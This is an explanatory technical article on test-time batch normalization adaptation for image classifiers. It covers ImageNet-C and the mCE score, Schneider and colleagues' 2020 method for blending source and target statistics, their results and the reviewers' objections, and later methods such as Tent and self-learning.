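# Steffen Schneider and colleagues on adapting batch normalization to corrupted images

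## Corruption benchmarks and the method proposed in 2020

Batch normalization (BN) adaptation is a way to make a trained image classifier more accurate on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded pictures. Most image classifiers of the late 2010s store a mean and a variance for each internal feature, measured on the training images. BN adaptation replaces these with means and variances measured on the degraded pictures, which requires no labels or further training. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) applied it to the standard benchmark for such degradation and argued that the benchmark's usual scores make classifiers look more fragile than they would be in many real uses. Steffen Schneider was then a doctoral student at the University of Tübingen and now heads a lab at Helmholtz Munich, a German research center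 (ELLIS, *Beyond the Thesis with Steffen Schneider*, 2025). He and Evgenia Rusak were equal first authors.

### ImageNet-C and its score

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers train classifiers on about 1.2 million of them and test on 50,000 others, the validation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruption algorithms to the validation images at five severities each, which gives 75 degraded copies of the set. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Four further corruptions, one per group, are for tuning. The benchmark measures average performance on degradations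 the classifier was not prepared for, unlike tests with adversarial examples, which an attacker tailors to a particular model. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, since a model fitted to them would look more robust than it is.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so a plain average of error rates would let the hard ones dominate. For each corruption *c*, the tester adds up the model's top-1 error (the share of images for which its best guess is wrong) over the five severities *s*, and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves as the yardstick. The average of the 15 ratios is the mean corruption error, or mCE:

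$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{c,s}^{\text{model}}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{c,s}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

Papers give the mean corruption error (mCE) as a percentage, and lower is better. It measures a model's error relative to AlexNet's, so it is not itself an error rate. AlexNet gets about 56% of the brightened images wrong and 92% of those with impulse noise, so a model that got 45% wrong on both would score 80 on the first and 49 on the second. AlexNet itself scores 100, and a weaker network can score higher, as the very small SqueezeNet does with 104.4. ResNet-50, the usual reference network in this research, has an mCE of 76.7, which corresponds to a top-1 error of about 61% on the corrupted images, against 24% on clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also compared only the rise in error from clean to corrupted images. ResNet-50 did slightly worse than AlexNet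 on this measure, so years of progress had lowered error on both clean and corrupted images without making networks more resilient to corruption.

### The argument for scoring models with adaptation

By convention, a model tested on ImageNet-C classifies each image without using information from the others, even if it has just processed ten thousand images with the same fog corruption. Schneider and colleagues call this the ad hoc setting.

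Schneider and colleagues objected that "many (but not all)" applications work under no such restriction, because they collect a series of images that share one corruption. Dirt on a factory camera's lens stays there from one part to the next. A hospital scanner that differs from the one used for the training data differs in much the same way for every patient, and a car in a sandstorm films similar conditions until the storm ends. These images are unlabeled, but the general effect of a corruption such as haze can be measured without labels. If a model can use that information, its ad hoc score will be lower than its accuracy in service. A website that sorts photographs from thousands of strangers has no such series to use, since the camera and lighting change each time.

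Schneider and colleagues keep ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error (mCE) and change only what information the model may use. For each corruption and severity, the tester splits the 50,000 images into batches of *n* and lets the model use the whole batch before it classifies any image in it. The ad hoc setting is the case *n* = 1. They call *n* = 8 partial adaptation, which tests how much a model can gain from very few images, and *n* = 50,000 full adaptation.

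Schneider and colleagues asked for adapted scores in addition to the ad hoc score. The ad hoc score describes how a model performs when it first encounters a corruption, as when a car enters a sandstorm, and the adapted scores describe how it performs after adjusting. Adapting makes the test easier in two ways. Every batch holds a single corruption at a single severity, and images may not come sorted this way in practice. Hendrycks and Dietterich also wanted to measure performance on novel corruptions, and a corruption is hardly novel after 50,000 images of it. Both are good reasons to keep reporting the ad hoc score alongside the adapted ones.

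### What a batch normalization layer computes

Most image networks of the time already had a place where information from a batch could enter. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of channels, or feature maps: grids of numbers, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern shows up at each position. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that puts every channel on a common scale, chiefly to speed up training. During training the layer takes all values of a channel in the current batch, across images and positions, and computes their mean μ and variance σ². (A batch of 32 images with 56 by 56 positions gives about 100,000 values, so even one image yields a rough estimate.) Each value *x* then becomes

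$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

where ε is a tiny constant that guards against division by zero. The scale γ and the shift β are the layer's affine parameters, which the network learns along with its other weights. They let it undo the normalization wherever that would help: with γ equal to the standard deviation and β equal to the mean, the original values come back.

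Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the layer's output for an image after training to depend only on that image, not on the others in its batch. So once training is over, they fixed μ and σ² at values estimated over the training set, and the layer applies the same linear function to every image.

The frozen mean and standard deviation suit new images that resemble the training images, but corruption can change both statistics. Low contrast, for example, weakens edges, so the values in an edge-detecting channel bunch together, while noise can spread them out. The layer still subtracts the old mean and divides by the old standard deviation, so its normalized values no longer have mean zero and variance one, the scale to which training fitted all the later weights. Each layer then passes its badly scaled output to the next, which carries the error through the network.

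The statistical name for the situation is covariate shift. Write *p*ₛ for the source distribution, which produced the training data, and *p*ₜ for the target distribution, which produces the images in use. There is covariate shift between them if

$$p_s(x)\neq p_t(x)\quad\text{while}\quad p_s(y\mid x)=p_t(y\mid x)$$

for images *x* and labels *y*. The pictures change and the relation between picture and label stays put: a dog in fog is still a dog. (Ioffe and Szegedy used the phrase "internal covariate shift" for something else, the drift in a layer's inputs while the network trains. Schneider and colleagues take no side on whether that explains why batch normalization works.) The hypothesis behind the 2020 method is that the move from clean to corrupted images shows up inside the network largely as changed means and variances. To the extent that this is true, measuring the means and variances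 afresh on corrupted images undoes the damage.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Ioffe and Szegedy ended their 2015 paper with a plan to test whether a network could generalize to new kinds of data, "perhaps with just a recomputation of the population means and variances".

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) used this recomputation, which they called AdaBN, in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Practical Domain Adaptation*. In a pilot experiment, they ran batches of images from the Caltech-256 dataset and Bing image search through one ImageNet network and recorded the BN means and variances for each batch. A linear classifier using only these statistics could separate the batches by source almost perfectly. Li and colleagues conjectured that a network's weights hold what it has learned about labels while its BN statistics hold the character of the data, so that one can replace the statistics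 and keep the weights. AdaBN computes the mean and variance of every unit over all the target images and normalizes with those, leaving the weights and affine parameters unchanged and requiring no tuning.

On Office-31, a set of 4,652 pictures of 31 kinds of object from three sources, AdaBN modestly raised average accuracy over the six possible transfers between sources, from 75.5% to 76.7%. Accuracy rose by about four points when a model trained on Amazon pictures was tested on webcam pictures, but fell by half a point in the opposite direction.

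Schneider had worked on related problems before 2020. In *Context-based Normalization of Histological Stains using Deep Convolutional Features*, Bug, Schneider and colleagues (2017) studied microscope images of stained tissue, whose color varies with dye concentration and slice thickness. They trained a network to recolor the images to match a reference protocol. Its central layer subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, as batch normalization does, but takes the scale and shift for each pixel from a second network that extracts the tissue's texture. The method is related to BN adaptation, but it recolors the images and needs training for each reference protocol, whereas BN adaptation adjusts the classifier and leaves the images unchanged.

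In *Multi-Task Generalization and Adaptation between Noisy Digit Datasets*, Schneider, Ecker and colleagues (2018) trained a digit classifier with roughly a million parameters, then adapted only its batch normalization statistics and affine parameters, about 8,000 values in total, to noisier images. On photographs of house numbers with the heaviest Gaussian noise, accuracy was 47% with the settings for the lightest noise and 77% after adaptation to the heavy noise. This adaptation required labels for the noisy images. When they tried existing label-free methods, adapting to noise was often harder than adapting to a different digit dataset, and they ended by asking whether the right settings could be inferred from the data without labels. The 2020 paper addresses that question for the statistics and leaves the affine parameters unchanged.

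### Blending old and new statistics

AdaBN presumes a good stock of target images. A car that has just driven into fog has only a few, and a mean or variance from a handful of images is unreliable. Schneider and colleagues therefore mix the new estimates with the stored ones:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N\mu_s+n\mu_t}{N+n},\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\frac{N\sigma_s^2+n\sigma_t^2}{N+n}$$

The subscript *s* marks the source statistics, which have weight *N*/(*N* + *n*), and *t* marks the estimates from *n* target images, which have weight *n*/(*N* + *n*). The pseudo sample size *N* is the number of source images the source statistics count for. Setting *N* = 0 discards the source statistics and gives AdaBN. As *N* → ∞, the formula approaches the frozen statistics of an ordinary network. With *N* = 16, a single target image has a weight of 1/17, or about 6%, and with 50,000 target images the source statistics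 have almost no weight.

Suppose, for example, that a channel has a source mean of 0 and a source variance of 1, while a batch of eight corrupted images has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4. With *N* = 16, the source statistics get a weight of 2/3 and the batch statistics 1/3, so the blended mean is 0.33 and the blended variance is 2/3 + 4/3 = 2. An activation of 2 then becomes (2 − 0.33)/√2 = 1.18.

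| Statistics in use | Mean | Variance | An activation of 2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only (*N* → ∞) | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Blended (*N* = 16, *n* = 8) | 0.33 | 2 | 1.18 |
| Target only (*N* = 0) | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |

The activation is a strong response under the source statistics, two standard deviations above the mean, but it is ordinary among the corrupted images. The blended statistics move its normalized value part of the way toward the one the corrupted images alone would give, and the learned γ and β then apply as before. The comparison to imaginary images is slightly inaccurate for the variance. Pooling 16 real source values with eight target values would also count the gap between the two means, giving a variance of 2.22 instead of 2.

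The choice of *N* trades one error against another. Take the mean alone, let each image supply one independent value, and let μₜ and σₜ² now stand for the true target values. The expected squared error of the blended mean is then

$$\left(\frac{N}{N+n}\right)^2(\mu_s-\mu_t)^2+\frac{n\,\sigma_t^2}{(N+n)^2}$$

The first term comes from the outdated source mean and grows with *N*. The second comes from the noise of a small sample and shrinks as *N* grows. Both appear in a bound that Schneider and colleagues prove for the distance between the blended and true statistics. Their sum is smallest at *N* = σₜ²/(μₛ − μₜ)², so when the shift is large, the source statistics should get little weight. If the invented channel had a true target mean of 1 and variance of 4, the best *N* would be 4, with an error of 0.33, while *N* = 0 and *N* = 16 would both give 0.5.

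Nobody can use that expression to choose *N* in practice, because it requires the statistics one is trying to estimate. Schneider and colleagues instead tried powers of two from 1 to 1,024 and kept the value with the lowest mCE on the four holdout corruptions. For batches of fewer than 32 images, they suggest an *N* between 8 and 128. With 100 or more images, *N* = 0 works well, and a few lines of code can implement it by switching the BN layers back to training mode and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Test images need shuffling first, which testers do not normally do, because a batch that contains a single breed of dog gives statistics that reflect the breed as much as the corruption.

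### How much of this was new

Three of the four NeurIPS reviewers of *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) said the technique was known or very close to earlier work. They were right about its core, since the method with *N* = 0 is AdaBN. The fourth reviewer identified the adjustment for sample size as new, even compared with what other groups were proposing at the same time.

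The application was also new. Researchers in domain adaptation had tested their methods on transfers between datasets, such as those in Office-31, while most work on corruptions had looked for better training procedures or architectures. Schneider and colleagues applied domain adaptation to the corrupted images in ImageNet-C. They tested 25 ready-made networks from a public library, along with the most robust models then available, which makes a fluke unlikely. For ResNet-50, full adaptation cut the mCE from 76.7 to 62.2.

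The referees disagreed more about the result's value. One thought the paper made a good case for adaptive evaluation and that existing benchmarks could add it with little effort, but noted that no experiment directly tests the hypothesis about means and variances. A gain in accuracy shows that correcting them helps, but not how much of the shift lies elsewhere in the distribution. Another suspected that the method mostly repairs a peculiarity of ImageNet-C, whose corruptions are artificial. This referee raised the paper's score from 4 to 6 after Schneider and colleagues replied, but still doubted that such shifts are the most common or important in reality. That doubt bears on the weakest part of the argument for adaptive evaluation, because Schneider and colleagues reason from cameras, scanners and cars but tested on no images from any such device, only on ImageNet-C and four other test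 sets built around ImageNet's classes.

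## What the 2020 experiments found

Adapting an ordinary ResNet-50 to the full set of corrupted images raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7% and lowered its mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 62.2. Schneider and colleagues adapted 25 ready-made networks using batches of 2,000 images, and all improved, typically by about ten points of mCE.

Those networks had no special training against corruption. The group also tested models that had such training, including the best on the benchmark at the time. Their training methods included stylized training, which uses photographs repainted in the style of artworks, and adversarial noise training, in which a second network learns to produce the noise that most damages the classifier's performance. They also included AugMix, which trains on random blends of simple image edits, and DeepAugment, which trains on images that an altered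 image-processing network has distorted. Adaptation still improved every model.

| Model | mCE, unadapted | mCE, 8 images | mCE, full adaptation | Accuracy, unadapted | Accuracy, full adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 | 39.2% | 50.7% |
| Stylized training | 69.3 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 45.2% | 53.1% |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 | 48.3% | 59.8% |
| Adversarial noise training | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 50.4% | 58.0% |
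| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.4 | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 | 58.1% | 64.5% |
| The same, on the larger ResNeXt-101 | 44.5 | 40.7 | 38.0 | 65.2% | 70.3% |

For every model except the plain ResNet-50, full adaptation here means batches of 4,096 images. DeepAugment with AugMix set a new record for a ResNet-50 at 45.4. The previous record holder, AssembleNet, which combines several training techniques, improved only from 52.3 to 50.1 with adaptation.

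Adaptation also changes the ranking of methods. Adversarial noise training beats AugMix by about two points without adaptation, but AugMix leads by 2.6 points with it. A plain ResNet-50 with adaptation scores better than either method without it. An engineer choosing a network for a factory camera could therefore pick the wrong one by looking only at scores without adaptation. This is perhaps the paper's best argument for publishing both scores.

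### How many images adaptation needs

A camera that has just met a new corruption cannot wait for 50,000 pictures of it. Schneider and colleagues therefore varied both the number of target images, *n*, and the pseudo sample size *N*, which sets the weight of the source statistics. These are some of the mCE values for ResNet-50:

| Target images | *N* = 1 | *N* = 8 | *N* = 16 | *N* = 32 | *N* = 64 | *N* = 128 |
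|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 1 | 117.8 | 72.8 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| *n* = 8 | 71.6 | 67.6 | 65.6 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| *n* = 32 | 64.5 | 63.9 | 63.4 | 62.7 | 62.2 | 63.2 |
| *n* = 128 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 62.5 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 61.6 |
| *n* = 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 61.9 |

With one image and *N* = 1, that image gets half the weight, and the network does worse than AlexNet. With one image and *N* = 16, the mCE falls by more than five points. Eight images and *N* = 32 lower it to 65.0, about four fifths of the way to the score with full adaptation. If the source statistics get no weight, it takes about eight images to match the unadapted score. Beyond about 32 images, the choice of *N* matters little.

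*MEMO* (2021), a paper on adapting to one test image at a time, repeated two of these measurements and got almost the same results: 71.4 with a single image and *N* = 16, and 61.6 with 256 images and *N* = 256.

The 2020 paper is inconsistent about how small a batch AugMix needs to beat AssembleNet's 52.3. Eight images are enough according to the text, but in the tables AugMix scores 55.4 with eight images and 52.0 with 32. The safer figure is 32, which also appears in the abstract.

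A device can keep a running mean and variance over the images it has seen and update them with each new one, so it does not have to hold a large batch in memory. Schneider and colleagues report that this closely matches full adaptation even when images arrive one at a time, and that decaying old values faster would suit conditions that drift.

### Why the old statistics help

The value of the source statistics in small batches follows from a short calculation. Write *d* for the shift μₜ − μₛ in a channel's mean. With one independent value per image, as before, the expected squared error of the blended mean is

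$$E(N)=\frac{N^2d^2+n\sigma_t^2}{(N+n)^2}$$

These are the two terms for the mean in Proposition 1, the bound that Schneider and colleagues prove. The derivative with respect to *N* is

$$\frac{dE}{dN}=\frac{2n\,(Nd^2-\sigma_t^2)}{(N+n)^3}$$

It is negative while *N* is below σₜ²/*d*² and positive above it, so the error is smallest at

$$N^*=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{d^2},\qquad E(N^*)=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{N^*+n}$$

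The minimum error is exactly what *N*\* + *n* target images would give without source statistics, so including the source mean is equivalent to adding *N*\* target images. If a corruption shifts the mean by a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = σₜ/4), then *N*\* = 16. With eight target images, the error is σₜ²/8 using those images alone, σₜ²/16 using the source mean alone, and σₜ²/24 using the best blend of the two.

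In the experiments, 16 was indeed the best *N* for one, two or four images. The best value then rose with *n*, although *N*\* does not depend on *n*. It was 32 for eight images and 64 for 32 images. For 128 images, 256 was the best of the values up to 256.

Among other simplifications, the calculation treats each image as supplying one independent value per channel, when it supplies thousands of correlated ones, and ignores that a corruption shifts some channels much more than others. Accounting for these two facts would change the constant, but would not make it depend on *n* as long as the errors simply add up across channels. The trend more likely comes from the standard deviation, which has its own term in Proposition 1, from errors that pass from layer to layer, or from how accuracy responds to the errors.

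With 128 images and *N* = 256, the source statistics carry two thirds of the weight, and the mCE is about 61.4. Full adaptation, with 50,000 images and practically no sampling error, gives a slightly worse mCE of 62.2. Sampling error cannot explain this difference. For this network, the statistics that classify best seem to lie somewhere between those of the clean and the corrupted images.

*Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics* (Kimura, 2025) derives the best weight for a training set of any size. For a very large training set, and without the terms Kimura adds for skewed distributions, this weight reduces to σₜ²/*d*². The extra terms are hard to justify if the aim is to minimize expected squared error, which does not depend on skewness for a weighted average of two independent sample means. Kimura ran no experiments to test whether the terms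 help.

Two referees of Schneider and colleagues' paper doubted Proposition 1 because it assumes that activations follow a normal distribution. The proposition gives a lower and an upper limit for the expected mismatch, and both referees also asked why anyone would choose *N* by minimizing the lower limit, since that doesn't guarantee a small mismatch. Neither objection affects the calculation for the mean, which is exact and needs only a finite variance. After the reply, one referee still thought the theoretical results "largely an afterthought". That seems fair because, although the results explain why a blend helps, the useful values of *N* came from testing on the holdout corruptions.

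### Where the gain shrinks or disappears

Schneider and colleagues tested whether batch normalization itself causes the fragility by trying two alternatives. GroupNorm normalizes groups of channels within each image, so it stores no statistics from training. Fixup chooses the initial weights so that a network can train without normalization layers. A ResNet-50 scores 72.4 with GroupNorm and 72.0 with Fixup, where lower is better. Both are somewhat better than ordinary batch normalization, at 76.7, but well short of batch normalization with adaptation, at 62.2. The much deeper ResNet-152 scores 65.4 with GroupNorm, 67.6 with Fixup, 69.3 with ordinary batch normalization and 58.0 with adaptation. Frozen statistics thus explain a few points of the weakness. Networks without them are still fragile, and they have no stored means and variances that a user could replace.

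Large-scale pretraining removed the benefit of adaptation. A ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet alone improved from 66.6 to 56.7, but the same network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images went from 51.7 to 51.6. A larger version, the strongest in that family, got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Self-learning, which updates a model's parameters from its own predictions, later did improve such a model. In SimCLRv2, a family of networks pretrained without labels, the ResNet-50 gained about four points and the ResNet-101 about one and a half, while the ResNet-152, the strongest, lost half a point.

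The paper's explanation is that pretraining on this scale can remove the shift in means and variances. One referee objected that no experiment had shown this, and none in the published version does either. The scores would be the same if the means and variances still shifted but the weights had become robust to the shift.

Schneider and colleagues also tested adaptation on images without artificial corruptions. It did not help on clean ImageNet images or on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in nearly the same way as the original validation set. With large batches, it left accuracy roughly unchanged, although *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) later reported a loss on clean images. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies, and error there stayed above 99% after adaptation. In *MEMO*, single-image adaptation raised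 the error of an Instagram-pretrained ResNeXt on ImageNet-A from 54.9% to 58.9%.

Three other tests allow a comparison with GroupNorm and Fixup. ObjectNet contains household objects photographed from unusual angles against unusual backgrounds, and ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. For the remaining test, the group drew 50,000 images from ImageNet-C and shuffled them, so that every batch mixed all corruptions and severities. The figures are top-1 error rates for ResNet-50, in percent:

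| Test set | Batch norm, unadapted | Batch norm, adapted | GroupNorm | Fixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 63.8 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 65.0 |
| ObjectNet | 78.2 | 76.0 | 70.8 | 71.5 |
| ImageNet-C, shuffled | 61.1 | 60.9 | 57.3 | 56.8 |

Adaptation lowers the error by 11.5 points when each batch holds one corruption, but by only 0.2 points when the images are shuffled so that batches mix corruptions. Means and variances computed over fog, noise and blur together describe none of them well. A user who cannot sort images by condition can therefore expect almost no gain from adapting on large batches, and would do better with GroupNorm or Fixup. Adapting to a single image uses no information from other images, so its gain of about five points of mCE would be the same in a mixed stream.

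These results were central to the dispute with the referee, who suspected that the method repairs a peculiarity of ImageNet-C and cited the lack of clear gains on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. Schneider and colleagues replied that those sets served as controls, because their images share no systematic change that new statistics could correct. They also added tests on ImageNet-R, where error fell by 1.8 to 5.3 points for all eight models they tried. The error of DeepAugment plus AugMix fell from 53.2% to 48.9%. *MEMO* found much the same gain for the plain ResNet-50, whose error fell from 63.9% to 59.7%.

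The ImageNet-R results answer the narrow form of the objection, since people made the pictures for their own purposes, without a corruption algorithm. But the gain is about a third of the one on ImageNet-C, and it appears only with batches of more than 32 images when the source statistics get no weight. Drawings are also very different from images taken through a dirty lens or by a new hospital scanner. The meta-review recommended acceptance because the added experiments had settled some of the major concerns.

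### How much of the lost accuracy adaptation explains

The paper's discussion makes a stronger claim than that adaptation helps: changed means and variances can "mostly" explain the accuracy that networks lose on corrupted images. Part of the support comes from the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one distribution has to move to become another. For two normal distributions of a single quantity, its square is

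$$W^2=(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2+(\sigma_t-\sigma_s)^2$$

Schneider and colleagues divided this distance by σₛ², so that channels with large values would not dominate, and averaged the result over the layers of a ResNet-50. They did this for all 19 corruptions at all five severities. The largest shifts were in the early and late layers that reduce the image's resolution.

Within each family of corruptions, error rises almost linearly with distance. This suggests a way to estimate a network's error on a new corruption without labels. The group fitted a line to the holdout corruption of each family and used it to predict the error on the test corruptions. For the unadapted network, the predictions were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points for noise, 7.0 for digital corruptions and about 11 for blur and weather. The lines differ between families, so distance alone does not determine the error. At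 a distance of 2, the fitted error is 51% for noise and 74% for blur.

The correlation also does not show that the shift in statistics causes the errors. A more severe corruption moves the statistics further and also destroys more of the picture, so distance and error would rise together even if the shift did no harm. The distance still predicts error after adaptation, when the network already uses the new means and variances. If the shift were the main problem, adaptation should recover more accuracy where the shift is larger. One referee asked whether it does, and the group found no such relationship.

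A reversed experiment gives better evidence of cause. The group took networks adapted to corrupted images and tested them on clean ones. With statistics from noisy images, the average error was about 94%, against 24% with the correct statistics. The weights and images were the same in both cases, so wrong statistics alone can make a network fail. A device that keeps its adapted statistics after the corruption ends could fail in the same way. But the test used clean images, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy lost on corrupted images is due to mismatched statistics.

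In the paper's results, ResNet-50 correctly classifies about 76.1% of clean images and 39.2% of corrupted ones, a loss of 36.9 points. Full adaptation recovers 11.5 of those points, or 31% of the loss. The same calculation by type of corruption gives 42% for digital, 33% for weather, 30% for noise and 22% for blur. These figures suggest that correcting the means and variances recovers about a third of the lost accuracy, rather than most of it.

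Adaptation cannot be expected to recover all 36.9 lost points, because some corrupted images no longer contain enough detail for anyone to classify them. But a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix reaches 64.5% accuracy after adaptation, so the same architecture can recover at least 25.3 of the lost points. Adapting the plain network recovers 45% of those 25.3 points.

The cause of the remaining loss of accuracy is unclear. A referee pointed out that Schneider and colleagues had not tested for changes in higher moments, such as the skewness of a channel's values, which updating the mean and variance does not correct. The analysis also treats every channel separately, so it misses changes in how channels vary together. Blur or noise may also remove some of the features a network relies on, in which case only different weights would help. The recovered third does support the paper's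 more modest conclusion that many of the features the network learned from clean photographs are still present in the corrupted ones, since this accuracy returns without any change to the weights.

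## How test-time adaptation developed from this baseline

At least three other groups worked on the same idea in 2020, and all three cited Schneider and colleagues' paper as concurrent work. Two only re-estimated the batch normalization statistics. The third also trained a small part of the network on the test images, and much of the later research built on that step.

### The parallel papers of 2020

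Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, based their method on how large services run their models. Servers process images in batches because graphics processors work more efficiently that way, so a whole batch is available for a few milliseconds before any prediction is due. The method uses only the statistics of that batch, which is BN adaptation with *N* = 0. With this method, a plain ResNet-50 reached an mCE of 60.28, compared with 62.2 in Schneider and colleagues' paper. Differences between the two trained networks could explain a gap that small.

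The group cared as much about calibration as about accuracy. A well-calibrated network is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, and the expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. New batch normalization statistics improved calibration on corrupted images. On ImageNet-V2 they lowered the calibration error from 0.085 to 0.065, but accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.3%. They also worsened the performance of a network trained on 300 million extra images.

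In one experiment, Nado and colleagues stored the statistics of the first batch of each corruption, reused them for every later batch, and lost very little accuracy. The gain therefore comes from statistics that suit the corruption, so in practice a device could measure them once and then classify each image independently of the others in its batch.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, adapted batch normalization with 32 images per corruption and severity. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7% and lowered its mCE to 64.9, close to the 64.5 that Schneider and colleagues measured with 32 images and almost no weight on the source statistics. They explained the gain using research on style transfer, where changing the mean and variance of a network's channels changes a picture's style but not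 its content. To check this, they compared BN statistics between batches in one randomly chosen layer. Two batches of different clean photographs had similar statistics, while clean and noisy versions of the same photographs differed more. This fits the idea that the statistics describe how the pictures look more than what they show, though one layer and one type of noise are weak evidence.

### Tent: training on the network's own confidence

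Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, kept the new statistics and added a training signal that needs no labels. The signal is the entropy of the network's predictions, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes and zero when it puts everything on one. The method processes a stream of images in batches, 64 at a time on ImageNet:

1. Each BN layer normalizes with the mean and variance of the current batch. Tent discards the source statistics.
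2. The network gives every image a probability *p*ᶜ for each class *c*. The user receives these predictions straight away.
3. Tent computes the entropy of each prediction, *H* = −Σ *p*ᶜ log *p*ᶜ.
4. Gradient descent moves the affine parameters γ and β of every BN layer slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy. These make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay frozen.
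5. The next batch passes through the network with the updated γ and β.

With two classes, a short calculation gives the effect of the fourth step. Let *z* be the log-odds of the first class and *p* its probability. Then

$$\frac{dH}{dz}=-z\,p\,(1-p)$$

If the network favors the first class, *z* is positive and the derivative is negative, so lowering the entropy increases *z*. If it favors the other class, lowering the entropy makes *z* more negative. Tent thus reinforces the network's existing predictions. This works when most of them are correct, because all images share the same γ and β, and a change that suits the correct majority can also shift some uncertain predictions to the correct class.

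On ImageNet-C, updating the batch normalization statistics alone gave a top-1 error of 49.9%, and Tent lowered it to 44.0% in one pass over the images. Tent failed on a harder task, in which a network trained on handwritten digits had to read photographed house numbers. It raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%, as one would expect when most of the guesses it reinforces are wrong.

Wang and colleagues also compared the features inside the network. Updating the BN statistics moved the features of noisy images back toward those of clean ones, while Tent moved them further away, toward the features of a network trained with the true labels of the noisy images. So some of the accuracy that BN adaptation does not recover seems to require features that differ from the clean ones, which restoring the old means and variances cannot produce.

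### The self-learning study

Schneider's own group took up this approach in a much larger comparison. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, tested entropy minimization against several forms of pseudo-labeling, in which the network's best guess for an image serves as its label. Ordinary training on such labels reacts strongly to wrong ones, so they proposed robust pseudo-labeling, which replaces the usual loss −log *p* with

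$$\ell=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1$$

where *p* is the probability the network gives to the guessed class. As *q* approaches zero, this becomes the usual loss. For larger *q*, it multiplies the pull of each label on that class's score by *p* to the power *q*. With *q* = 0.8, a guess held with 90% confidence loses 8% of its pull and one held with 10% confidence loses 84%. The doubtful labels still count a little, and the method worked best when it used every image without a confidence threshold.

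These are mCE values on ImageNet-C:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ResNeXt-101 | ResNeXt-101, Instagram-pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 76.7 | 66.6 | 51.7 |
| BN adaptation | 62.2 | 56.8 | 51.8 |
| Tent | 53.5 | – | – |
| Entropy minimization, tuned | 51.6 | 44.3 | 40.8 |
| Robust pseudo-labeling | 50.5 | 43.2 | 40.9 |

For the ResNet-50, BN adaptation accounts for 14.5 of the 26.2 points that the best method gains. Tent and the tuned entropy minimization use the same loss, so nearly two of the three points between Tent and robust pseudo-labeling come from a better learning rate and number of passes, and about one comes from robust pseudo-labeling's new loss.

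Self-learning lowered the mCE by almost 11 points on the Instagram-pretrained network, where BN adaptation had failed. Adaptation could therefore still improve the pretrained network substantially, but updating the means and variances was not enough. Self-learning also lowered the mCE of the strongest network in the study, an EfficientNet-L2, from 28.3 to 22.0.

The study includes a test on real hospital data, the kind of application the 2020 paper had argued for without evidence. Self-learning helped on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the training and test images come from different hospitals. It failed on two other real datasets that mix many conditions, one of them a set of satellite images.

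Adaptation had uneven results on drawings and other renditions. On a set of infographics, it raised the EfficientNet-L2's error from 77.9% to 94.3% but lowered a plain ResNet-50's from 89.6% to 85.1%, so a high initial error does not by itself predict that adaptation will fail.

Self-learning also has drawbacks that BN adaptation avoids. It raised the calibration error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 2.3% to 10.6%, because it trains the network to be confident. Accuracy also collapsed after enough passes over the data. Rusak and colleagues used the four holdout corruptions to choose when to stop, but warned that this choice might not carry over to every shift in practice.

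### What to adapt in a vision transformer

Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence, had become a common alternative to convolutional networks by then. They normally use layer normalization, which, like GroupNorm, stores no statistics from training, so BN adaptation has nothing to replace. Their weights can still be trained on unlabeled images.

Rusak and colleagues tried this on a small transformer, ViT-S/16, which had learned its features without labels through a method called DINO. They continued the DINO training on the corrupted images and varied which parameters could change:

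| Parameters adapted | mCE |
|---|---|
| None | 62.3 |
| Affine layers | 51.8 |
| Bottleneck layers | 46.8 |
| Linear layers | 45.2 |
| All weights | 43.5 |

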